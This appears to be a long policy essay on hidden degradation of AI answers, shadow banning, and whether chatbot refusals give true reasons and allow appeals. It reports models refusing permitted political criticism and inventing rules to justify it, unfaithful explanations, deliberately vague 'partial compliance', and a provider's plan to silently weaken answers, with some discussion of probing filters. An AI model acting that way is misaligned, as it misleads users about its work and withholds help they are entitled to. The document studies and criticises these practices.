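A customer who selects Fable will assume that the answer is Fable's real attempt. If the provider has made that attempt worse, it has deliberately misled the customer. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the policy, and that a drug trial isn't fraudulent when participants accept that they may receive a placebo. But those participants know they are in a trial and agree to the uncertainty beforehand. Few of Fable's customers would have read 319 pages, and the shorter launch post gave them the impression that Anthropic would always announce a restriction.

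The policy was also hard to reconcile with the ban on deceptive sandbagging in Claude's constitution. The model wasn't breaking that rule, since the company was altering the model from outside, but the user would get the same misleading answer. The system card assesses a related risk, that a misaligned model might undermine research at other large AI developers. Mowshowitz noticed the tension between worrying about that risk and building the restriction.

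The practical harm is easiest to see in software. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described training a small model to sort search results for a travel app. Ordinary companies now do much of the work that only AI laboratories did five years ago, so Ready could not tell where "frontier" development began. If Claude gave bad advice on that part of the app, the cause might be a model error, an impossible problem or a hidden policy. Depending on the cause, Ready might need to add context, give up or switch tools, and could waste days on the wrong response.

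Research is more vulnerable to hidden weakening because a weak answer can end up as a published result. Suppose a doctoral student has invented a training method and asks Fable to program the standard method for comparison. If a hidden filter makes the standard version slightly worse, the student's method appears better. The code runs and nobody has written anything false, but other researchers may spend months building on an improvement that doesn't exist. A visible switch to Opus might also produce a weaker comparison, but the student would know to check it.

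Hidden weakening also distorts outside testing of the model. Anthropic's June card reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, Fable triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. Because the card discloses this, readers can see that the score partly reflects Opus's performance. An outsider who tested a secretly limited model would report one score that mixed two levels of ability without knowing it.

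Anthropic also had a commercial interest. The people it planned to mislead were the ones most likely to build competing products, and the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Terms that prohibit customers from building rivals are common, and Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for a company to enforce them. Commercial and safety motives can both be genuine. Customers can at least see what an open restriction blocks and argue about which motive explains it, but they have to take the company's word for the scope of a hidden one. The company also benefits commercially if that hidden scope expands.

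A user who doesn't know about a restriction can't contest it, apply for an exemption, or take the question to another provider. The provider also loses reports from wrongly flagged users, its best source of information about errors. Anthropic said the hidden approach would produce very few false positives. It could test that on examples it chose, but users could not have reported the false positives it hadn't anticipated.

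### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Anthropic's argument might still hold if the visible filter flagged enough extra people. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests and can choose between a narrow hidden filter and a broader visible one. The hidden filter flags 3,000 requests, which matches Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. The other figures are invented.

| | Hidden filter | Visible filter |
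|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 600 | 4,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

Let *h* be the average harm a hidden error does to a legitimate user, and *v* the average harm a visible one does. The hidden filter does less total harm to legitimate users only if 600*h* is less than 4,000*v*, which means the average hidden error must do less than about 6.7 times as much harm as the average visible one.

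A visible error usually does little harm. The user reads a notice and accepts Opus's answer or rewords the question, which might take five minutes. Sometimes the weaker model fails at a task Fable would have completed. On Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. If fallback caused the whole gap, roughly one in six of the affected trials failed because of it. That is a substantial loss on hard programming tasks, though a user who has seen the notice knows that fallback may be the cause of a failure.

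If each visible error wastes five minutes, the hidden filter does less harm only if its errors waste less than about 33 minutes each on average. Many would waste almost no time, because the weakened answer would still be good enough, but a few would waste a lot. Suppose most hidden errors also waste five minutes, but some waste an eight-hour working day while a programmer hunts for a fault that the filter introduced. The two filters then do about equal harm when 36 of the 600 hidden errors, or 6%, waste a full day. The doctoral student with the false result would lose far more than a day, so a handful of cases like that could make the hidden filter more harmful.

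The sum counts only people whom a filter flagged, but hidden weakening also affects people who were never flagged, because anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning may wonder whether it was deliberate. This is Mowshowitz's main objection. He would rather see ten times as many open switches to Opus than have users worry about 3% of their requests, which is 300,000 requests in the example. Even if each hidden error wastes only five minutes, the hidden filter's total advantage is 17,000 minutes, or 3.4 seconds for each of those requests. Checking a suspicious answer takes longer than that. The 3% is his illustration, not a measurement, but suspicion would have to be very rare for the conclusion to change.

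The error counts won't stay fixed either. Users complain about visible false positives, which gives a provider the evidence and the incentive to reduce them. If a provider cut the 4,000 visible errors by 85%, as Anthropic did with biology-related switches in August, 600 would remain. The hidden filter makes the same number, so hiding would then have no advantage. Anthropic's percentage covers all switches, not only mistaken ones, so this example shows what is possible and doesn't predict what a given provider would achieve.

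However, the calculation leaves out the harm that the filter is meant to prevent. If visible notices helped even one group build a weapon, the damage could outweigh all the time that legitimate users lost. A provider that relied on this argument for secrecy would need evidence that secrecy stops dangerous users whom a broad visible filter would miss. Anthropic had not made so strong a claim about AI development, where it was unsure how severe the risk was.

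The total also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. All 600 might fall on a few small companies whose ordinary work looks like frontier research. Many people would also reject adding up lost minutes, because it treats deception as harmless when it wastes no time. A customer whose weakened answer happened to be adequate has still been misled about what they bought.

### Shadow banning and the Amsterdam judgment

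Social media companies have long had a similar argument for shadow banning, which means hiding a user's posts or account from others without telling the user. A spammer who doesn't know about a ban may keep posting to nobody instead of opening a new account. The Santa Clara Principles nevertheless count downranking as an enforcement action that calls for notice, and a Dutch court has considered a case in which a hidden restriction was applied to the wrong person.

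In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher who paid for a Premium account on X, posted a criticism of a European Commission proposal on detecting child abuse images. X then made his account harder to find in search. He learned of this from people who had trouble finding him, and X sent generic replies to his enquiries. X eventually linked the restriction to its policy on child sexual exploitation. A system meant to detect abusers had apparently flagged someone discussing a proposed law on abuse images, much as a biology classifier can flag a student who asks about a toxin.

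In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying customer. It held that X could not rely on a clause letting it restrict the service as it pleased, because the clause was unfair to consumers. It also found that X had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to give him a proper statement of reasons and a usable point of contact. In a related case, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR.

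The contract reasoning carries over best to chatbots. Fable cost about twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models at launch, and a customer who pays that price for a deliberately weakened answer has a complaint much like Mekić's. The comparison has limits, since a first-instance Dutch ruling does not bind courts in other countries, and Anthropic's terms prohibited the work the company was targeting. But a customer flagged by mistake would not have broken those terms. The Digital Services Act helps less because a weakened answer is not information that the user provided.

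In *An end to shadow banning?* (2023), the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen defines shadow banning as a moderation sanction that the affected person cannot detect. He argues that the duty to notify users in the EU's Digital Services Act in effect prohibits it, with narrow exceptions. But platforms rank every post, so even with a notice rule, he points out, somebody has to decide whether a low position is a sanction or the ordinary result of ranking. The problem is worse with chatbots, because every answer falls short of the best possible one and a user who receives a poor answer has no neutral version to compare it with.

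Hidden weakening is also harder to discover than a shadow ban. Mekić's acquaintances could search for his account and tell him what they saw, but nobody else sees a user's private conversation with a chatbot. The damage is also different, because X did not change the wording of Mekić's posts, whereas a chatbot that silently degrades its response gives the user a faulty answer, which they may then build into a program or repeat to a patient.

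### Whether secrecy could ever be justified

The three-part test that Kaye wanted companies to apply to their own rules is useful for examining a proposed exception. The first part requires a public and precise rule. Anthropic did publish a rule, so this wasn't quite the secret restriction that Kaye condemned, but the company kept the rule's application secret. A person could read that some requests about training infrastructure would get weaker answers but couldn't find out whether theirs had. Ready's difficulty in locating the boundary suggests that the rule wasn't precise enough either.

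National security is one of the aims Article 19 lists, and keeping military rivals from improving their chips could plausibly qualify. Protecting a company's lead over its competitors does not qualify, except perhaps where it protects trade secrets as part of other people's rights. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had trained Fable on internal documents and feared that it would reveal them. That would be a better reason than rivalry, but it would justify keeping the documents' contents out of answers, not making answers worse.

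The June policy clearly fails the necessity test, because Anthropic itself adopted a less intrusive measure within days. One could object that the two measures aren't equivalent, because the visible filter protects less well or catches more innocent people. But the burden of proof lies with whoever imposes the restriction, and admitting uncertainty about the risk falls far short of showing a direct and immediate connection between a request and a threat.

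Some secrecy is easier to defend than hidden weakening. The Santa Clara Principles allow exceptions to notice for cases such as spam and malware, and the Digital Services Act has one for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. Similarly, a provider that discovers thousands of fake accounts copying its model might reasonably watch them for a week before closing them, because an immediate warning would let the operators destroy evidence. This secrecy would be temporary and based on evidence about particular accounts. The provider could also keep the details of its classifiers secret indefinitely, and neither measure would require it to give anyone a bad answer.

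Secretly sabotaging an answer is easiest to justify when someone seeks instructions for a nerve agent. A person who is openly refused knows to look elsewhere, while a subtly wrong recipe might waste months of their effort. But a classifier that flags weapon-makers also flags chemists, and a wrong instruction about a toxic compound could injure the chemist or a colleague. Deception often seems most tempting on subjects where an undetected error is most dangerous. An open refusal protects the public without that risk, and the provider can report a credible threat to the police.

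A blanket exception for hidden weakening therefore doesn't pass. A narrow exception that delays notice during an investigation might pass if it has a time limit and needs approval from someone outside the team that wants the secrecy.

### When a bad answer is not a hidden restriction

Once a company has admitted that it planned to degrade answers silently, users have some reason to suspect this whenever a model performs badly, though most poor answers have more ordinary causes. In August and September 2025, many Claude users complained that the model had got worse, and some thought Anthropic was lowering quality to save money. The company traced the problem to three overlapping technical faults, one of which sent requests to servers configured for a different purpose. In the worst hour, that fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Goldman notes that developers complained again in early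 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code.

An unannounced change that makes a product worse deserves criticism, but it is silent degradation in the sense used here only if the provider meant to weaken the answers. Intent matters because it affects the remedy. A provider that weakens answers deliberately can stop or tell users each time, but one that doesn't know about a fault has to find it first by testing.

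Testing can show that a model gives worse answers on one subject than on another. In November 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, using programming tasks that differed only in details such as who would use the software. Its researchers ran the downloadable model themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not interfere. With no politically sensitive words in the prompt, 19% of the programs contained serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

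Location should not affect how securely a program handles passwords, so a comparison like this is much stronger evidence than one user's complaint. When the buyer is in Tibet, about eight more programs in every hundred are flawed, and nothing in the answer reveals the flaws. The model also refused some requests openly, so those users at least knew they had no program. It declined 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning.

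The test doesn't show that anyone at DeepSeek wanted the Tibetan code to be insecure. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect was unintended, and that training the model to follow China's political content rules taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. That is plausible, since training on one kind of behaviour can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, but the researchers didn't test it directly. DeepSeek would owe its users a warning and a repair whichever explanation is right, but only proof of intent would make the case like Fable's.

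In November 2026, Anthropic denied an accusation that Claude had sabotaged code. The company's June policy makes such a charge easier to believe, but it is not evidence for it. Anthropic had replaced that policy five months earlier, and even the original version concerned only a narrow kind of AI development. Faulty code proves little, because models write faulty code for everyone. A convincing accusation would need something like CrowdStrike's comparison, which repeated the same task many times and changed only the suspected trigger. Even a clear difference in the results would not show whether the company had intended it.

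Anthropic could truthfully deny telling Claude to sabotage anything and still be wrong about how the model behaves, if training had caused side effects like those CrowdStrike suspects. To rule out a deliberate restriction, the company could check a record of every filter, altered prompt and steering vector it had applied to the conversation. If the record were empty, Anthropic would still have to test whether the problem came from the model itself.

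## Giving reasons that are true and usable

A provider that keeps a record of its filters can tell users truthfully when a filter has blocked an answer. Chatbots also explain refusals themselves, either in the refusal or when the user asks. These explanations may be wrong even when they sound reasonable and confident.

### Why a chatbot may invent its reason

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely words one after another. It has no log of its calculations to consult. If a student asks why it wouldn't discuss botulinum toxin, the model uses the question and its own refusal to produce the kind of explanation that usually follows such a refusal. It will probably mention safety, the law or company policy, whether or not these affected the decision.

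*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a chat model with no reasoning stage must decide whether to refuse before it produces the first word of its reply, so any reason it gives comes after the decision. Other models reason in writing before they answer. In four open models of this kind, the researchers found that keeping a particular passage of reasoning the same made the outcome much more consistent, so the reasoning did affect whether the model refused.

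A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces included that fact.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested explanations that anyone could check. The study had small open models choose among several films or people, each described in a short profile, and then name what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile.

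Rastogi also added facts that really were missing, to see whether the choice changed. One model had rejected a film, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of death, the model switched to that film, so the stated reason had apparently affected its choice. Across three models, adding the fact a model had named led it to choose the rejected option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. When only one of the two additions had this effect, it was the named fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Three other models did not clearly show the same effect.

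Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got more encouraging results from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other AI models played the observers and made each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

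gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they would gain 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge.

But 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

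The survey reports mixed results on whether models have privileged access to their inner states. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, partly because a model may offer a coherent but misleading rationale to please the user. These experiments mostly concerned classifications and dilemmas, so their percentages don't measure how often a chatbot misreports why it refused. They do show that stated reasons can carry information and still be false in a particular case, and a user who sees one refusal can't tell whether the reason given is true.

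### Reasons that the system records

When a safety classifier blocks an answer, the software enforcing the block can record which classifier acted, which category it assigned, and whether it flagged the question or the reply. The message to the user can then be based directly on that record.

A classifier is a trained model, so the record won't show which features of the question led it to that category. The category may also be wrong. But if a filter mistakes a student's textbook question about Botox for one about weapons, the explanation "a filter put your question in the biological weapons category" is still true, and it lets the student see the mistake.

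Instructions are harder to report accurately as reasons for a refusal. If the system prompt limits a chatbot to organic chemistry, the app's developer can truthfully tell users so. But the model determines how that instruction applies to each request, so the developer doesn't know whether it caused a particular refusal.

Refusals that come from training leave no record. A provider could have the model pick the rule it is applying from a fixed list before it writes its reply, and save the choice. Yamaguchi and colleagues' result gives some hope that a choice made beforehand would influence the outcome. The chosen rule might not be the real cause of the refusal, but the provider could at least check how often the model cites a rule in one conversation and ignores it in the next. Without something like this, the provider can truthfully say only that the model declined and nobody knows exactly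 why.

Few refusals currently name a rule. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models released between 2024 and 2026. Of the refusals that the models wrote, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's policy and 1% cited an inability. An ethical reason such as "this could hurt people" may be true, but it doesn't tell the user what the provider's rule is. It also puts the responsibility for the refusal on the user. That may be fair for the requests in this study, which a safety taxonomy had labelled unsafe, but it is less fair to a student whom the model has misunderstood.

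### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

*Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, sets a useful standard: a model's account of what it refuses is informative only if it predicts what the model refuses. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published evidence that several well-known models fail this standard when users ask them to criticise political leaders.

The Board's researchers tested 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that either have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the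 government in general.

Seven prompts covered three kinds of request:

- critical material, meaning a flyer for a protest and a satirical limerick;
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it;
- violent material, meaning an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

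The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. The researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the content filters those services add, so the results describe the models and not the filters.

An automated classifier sorted the responses into refusals and compliance and agreed with human reviewers on about 97% of a test sample. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal, so the figures include some evasive answers as well as open refusals.

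Models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. In the Board's statistical model, which allowed for differences between AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval was wide (2.8 to 27), as one might expect with only ten jurisdictions. Refusals of the other two kinds of request did not differ significantly between the legal settings. Models refused 41% of opinion requests and more than 90% of violent ones in both groups.

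The average covers large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% for permissive jurisdictions and 24% for restrictive ones. For other models, the refusal rate was much higher for restrictive jurisdictions. It rose from 16% to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's shorthand for a September 2025 version of Sonnet 4.5), from 1% to 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0% to 30% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 4% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 7% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Most models also refused to write a protest flyer more often than a limerick.

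When models gave opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments, and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk in their rationale, compared with 12% of those for permissive jurisdictions.

### A ban that applied to some leaders

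The flyers about named leaders give the clearest evidence of invented reasons. The table shows how many of five requests each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not given | 5 | 5 |
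| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to criticise Erdoğan, it cited a rule against flyers about world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then wrote all five flyers criticising Trump and all five criticising King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer about Xi, saying that it doesn't attack world leaders, yet it wrote every flyer about Trump and Erdoğan. According to the Oversight Board, every model except Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast sometimes claimed that it could not target particular leaders and at other times targeted them. The Board found no sign that the rules existed.

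Other refusals cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch (Gemini 3 Pro), or Saudi laws on public discourse (DeepSeek-V3). These reasons fit the overall pattern better than a universal ban does, but the Board warns that they aren't reliable either. The requests came from Australia, where it is legal to criticise the King of Thailand, so Thai law would not justify the refusal even if it had influenced the model.

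Some models may have been cautious because a flyer can get a protester arrested in Bangkok. Danger would be a respectable reason to refuse, and several refusals mentioned it, but a chatbot that refuses for that reason should say so. Danger also doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, which had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions despite its strong protection of speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for flyers about Lai.

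The study has limits. Only two prompts, both in English, asked for critical material, and with five repetitions per leader, a difference between four refusals and five means little. The researchers also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which an ordinary chatbot's instructions may not do. Consumer apps add their own instructions and filters, so their users may see more refusals or different ones. All ten model versions date from April 2025 to February 2026, and the companies have since released newer models. A trust set up with Meta's money funds the Board, and one of the models was Meta's, though the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.

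The study's most important limitation is that it can't show why the pattern exists. Training text, later training on good and bad replies, a deliberate restriction or some mixture could all produce it. But the finding about reasons holds whatever the cause, because Claude Sonnet 4's refusals did not come from a rule covering every political figure in every country.

### The notice that the Board wants

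The Oversight Board asks companies to give users "clear and specific notice" when legal restrictions lead to a refusal or influence an answer, and to identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. Its executive summary extends this to explicit company policy, formal government requests and informal government pressure. The Board had earlier persuaded Meta to tell users whether a government request led to a post's removal, and it reports that Meta began doing so in 2024.

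It also wants AI companies to:

- disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage, from training to after release;
- publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law;
- look for speech restrictions that models have picked up unintentionally, and correct them;
- explain their safety measures to business and government customers in standard documents.

A company can give the notice when it knows about the restriction. If Thailand ordered a provider to block criticism of the king, the provider could cite the order. But if a model's tendency to refuse such requests came from its training text, there would be no order to cite, and the company might not know about the tendency. Software that named Thai law in every refusal about Thailand would then be giving a reason without evidence for it, just as the models did. The company would have to find the pattern through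 repeated testing, then correct it or disclose it as a known fault.

Informal pressure is the hardest case. An official might call an executive, who then asks the training team to be more careful about a subject. Six months later, the model might refuse to help with a flyer on that subject. Nobody could connect the refusal to the call unless the company had logged the call and the change that followed. The wider version of the Board's notice therefore depends on companies keeping such records long before any user asks a question.

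### Whether reasons help users

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The models predate 2025. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, with the rest split between losses and ties. Refusals on technical grounds won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

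Among the ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. The same increase in similarity to the user's prompt was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch treats both as rough signs that a refusal was tailored to the request. But a long refusal might contain an explanation, a suggestion or a lecture, and the study didn't check whether the reasons were true.

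Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a particular motive for a question and then rate the reply, and collected 3,840 ratings. GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrote the replies in five styles. The table shows how much each style changed the ratings, on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

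| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague answer that hides the refusal | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Adding a reason raised transparency by about 1.5 points and satisfaction by about 0.8, and reduced frustration by about half a point. That is a worthwhile improvement for a sentence or two, although people who wanted an answer were still fairly unhappy not to get one.

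The last row is more worrying. The researchers recommend this style, which they call partial compliance and define as appearing cooperative while being deliberately vague. The reply never mentions that anything is missing, yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason. They were judging how open the reply seemed, so their ratings wouldn't reflect an omission they hadn't noticed.

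A provider that trained its models to maximise these ratings would therefore push them towards withholding information without telling the user. The Chatbot Arena results create a similar incentive, because technical refusals did better than ethical ones. A chatbot could improve its score by claiming that it can't answer when in fact its provider doesn't allow it to. Satisfaction surveys can help a provider choose between two honest explanations, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether to be honest.

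In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals lowered the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for chatbot providers, who could never write each one by hand. That year, Jhaver and other colleagues also surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. They found that 37% did not understand why, and that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

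In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Messages that explained causes were associated with less repeated rule-breaking, while longer messages were associated with more, especially after serious violations. The study is observational, so moderators may have written more to people who were already likely to reoffend. Even so, it does not support the idea that a longer explanation is always better.

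These findings only partly apply to chatbots. An explanation on Reddit helps because it teaches people to follow the rule next time. The pharmacy student broke no rule, so has nothing to learn from a correction. A reason is useful to someone in that position if it helps them decide whether to reword the question, ask elsewhere or report a mistake. None of these studies measured whether people made that choice well, and an experiment that did would be more valuable than another satisfaction survey.

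### What the software receives

Apps need reasons that a program can act on, usually short codes. According to the providers' 2025 developer documentation, with one later addition from Anthropic, the main interfaces return the following when something blocks an answer.

| Interface | What the code can tell the app |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Whether a filter blocked the prompt or stopped the answer; a reason such as safety, prohibited content or a listed term; ratings for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content |
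| Microsoft Azure, for OpenAI models | Whether a filter acted on the prompt or the answer; the category (hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm) and its severity; whether the filter detected an attempt to get past the safeguards |
| OpenAI | That a content filter cut the answer short; in some settings, a separate field with refusal text that the model wrote |
| Anthropic Claude | That the response ended in a refusal; in June 2026 Anthropic promised to return a reason for flagged requests as well |

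Under the Santa Clara Principles, a notice should state the content concerned, the specific clause it broke, how it was detected and any part a state played. Google's and Microsoft's codes come closest to this standard. They distinguish the prompt from the answer, give a category, and make clear that an automated filter acted. But "dangerous content" is a broad category, not a specific clause that a user could look up and dispute. None of the 2025 codes identifies a government demand or includes a way to contest the decision.

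A bigger gap is that these codes mostly describe filters. In the test by Li and colleagues, a filter blocked 2% of requests and returned an error, while the models themselves refused 77%, so only about one in forty declined requests came with a filter's code. To the app's software, a refusal written by the model usually looks like any other finished answer. OpenAI's separate refusal field helps an app detect these refusals, but the model writes the text in that field, so it has all the weaknesses of a model's explanation.

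A more useful code would first state whether the refusal came from the model, a filter, the app's instructions or a legal order. It would then give the category, a link to the published rule, and the jurisdiction if a state was involved. "Source unknown" should be a permitted value, because otherwise developers will enter whichever reason seems most likely. An app could turn these fields into a sentence in its own style without asking the model to explain the refusal.

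### Naming the category but not the trigger

Even a notice that gives no reason can help people who are probing a filter, and a detailed reason helps them more. A numerical score is particularly risky because it shows whether each new attempt is getting closer to success. Li and colleagues worried that even their study of how models word refusals might help such people, so they left out how safety systems work.

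A provider can make the same separation by naming the category behind a refusal without revealing what triggered it. Most people with bad intentions learn very little from the category, because someone who has asked how to make a nerve agent already knows what the request was about. A wrongly flagged user learns much more. For example, a student who sees "biological weapons" after asking about Botox can recognise the error and add context without knowing which word caused it.

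Naming the category helps people evade the filters, but only a little. The label shows someone who has disguised a request that the disguise failed and, if the provider runs several filters, which one to work on. But any open refusal also shows that the disguise failed, and on Claude the name of the fallback model already suggests which filter acted.

The category also has to be narrow enough to use. One of the moderation experts interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok tells people only that it removed something "because of a Community Guidelines violation", so they don't know what they did wrong. For a chatbot's refusal, "biology" is better but still too broad, and "toxins" is about right. A category that matches only one method of evasion is too narrow, because it is in effect the trigger.

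A simple rule for how much detail to give is to name any category that the provider's public rules already describe. The refusal then reveals nothing new except that the rule applied. Linking to the rule may also make the process seem more transparent. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,936 people in which showing the community guidelines had this effect. The participants were reporting other people's posts, though, and hadn't had anything refused.

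The objection is much weaker outside dangerous subjects. A person who learns exactly why a chatbot won't criticise a president gains no ability to hurt anyone. Even on dangerous subjects, a provider could tell a laboratory whose identity and purpose it has checked more about biology blocks than it tells the general public.

### Rewriting one refusal

Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to criticise Erdoğan amounted to this:

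> "I can't make flyers that attack political leaders. That goes for leaders everywhere."

A user would probably believe it, because it sounds like a policy and seems even-handed. They might give up on the flyer, and they would have no reason to suspect that the same model writes flyers against other presidents. If no filter acted and the provider has no such rule, a truthful version would be:

> "I haven't written this flyer. I can't reliably tell you why I declined, and I don't know of any published rule against criticising political leaders. Asking again may work, or you could try another chatbot. You can report this refusal with the button below."

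The model can include the part about published rules only if the provider has given it the current rules to check. Checking might make the explanation unnecessary, because if the model finds no such rule, it no longer has its stated reason for refusing and should probably write the flyer.

If the provider did have a restriction on record, the message should come from that record. It might tell the user that the service doesn't produce criticism of the president for people in Turkey, cite the Turkish law, and add that the restriction applies only there. A user in Brisbane who received that message would know that the provider had applied the restriction to the wrong person.

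## Offering a way to contest a refusal

Someone in Brisbane may learn that a restriction meant for users in Turkey blocked their flyer, but the explanation alone doesn't get them the flyer. They also need recourse, which is any way to have a refusal reconsidered, such as an appeal, or to get the withheld help legitimately.

### From rewording to an outside body

The table lists seven forms of recourse, roughly in order of the provider's cost per case, and compares them with three of the conditions the Santa Clara Principles set for appeals on a platform.

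| Recourse | New human reviewer? | Can the user add information? | Result with reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or adding context | No | Yes | No |
| Automatic second review | No, though a different model may decide | If the provider includes a text box | Possibly, but automated |
| Report button | Perhaps, but the user won't know | Usually a short comment | No |
| User-set filter levels | No | No | No |
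| Verified access | Not guaranteed | Yes, about the person and their work | Not guaranteed |
| Human appeal | Yes, if the provider keeps the roles separate | Yes | Yes |
| Outside body | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rewording a refused question takes a minute and often works. The pharmacy student could add that the question about botulinum toxin is for an exam, but anyone can type that, so a filter that guards against weapons can't give it much weight. Rewording can also look suspicious, because a student who sends six versions of a blocked question behaves much like someone searching for a gap in the filter. A provider that suggests rewording but restricts accounts for probing could penalize the student for doing what it suggested.

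In an automatic second review, a slower and more capable model rereads the disputed request along with anything the user has added. This could correct a refusal triggered by one alarming word, but it also gives an attacker a second chance. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the second model wrongly releases 5% of those the filter caught. The share of dangerous requests that get through then rises from 1% to 5.95%. That increase is unacceptable for requests about nerve agents but tolerable for requests about protest flyers, so a provider should offer second reviews only on some subjects.

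A report button takes little work to run because nobody has to reply to the user, but without a reply it isn't an appeal. A provider could make the button more useful by recording who reported which refusal and telling those users to ask again once it has corrected the filter.

### Letting users set the filter

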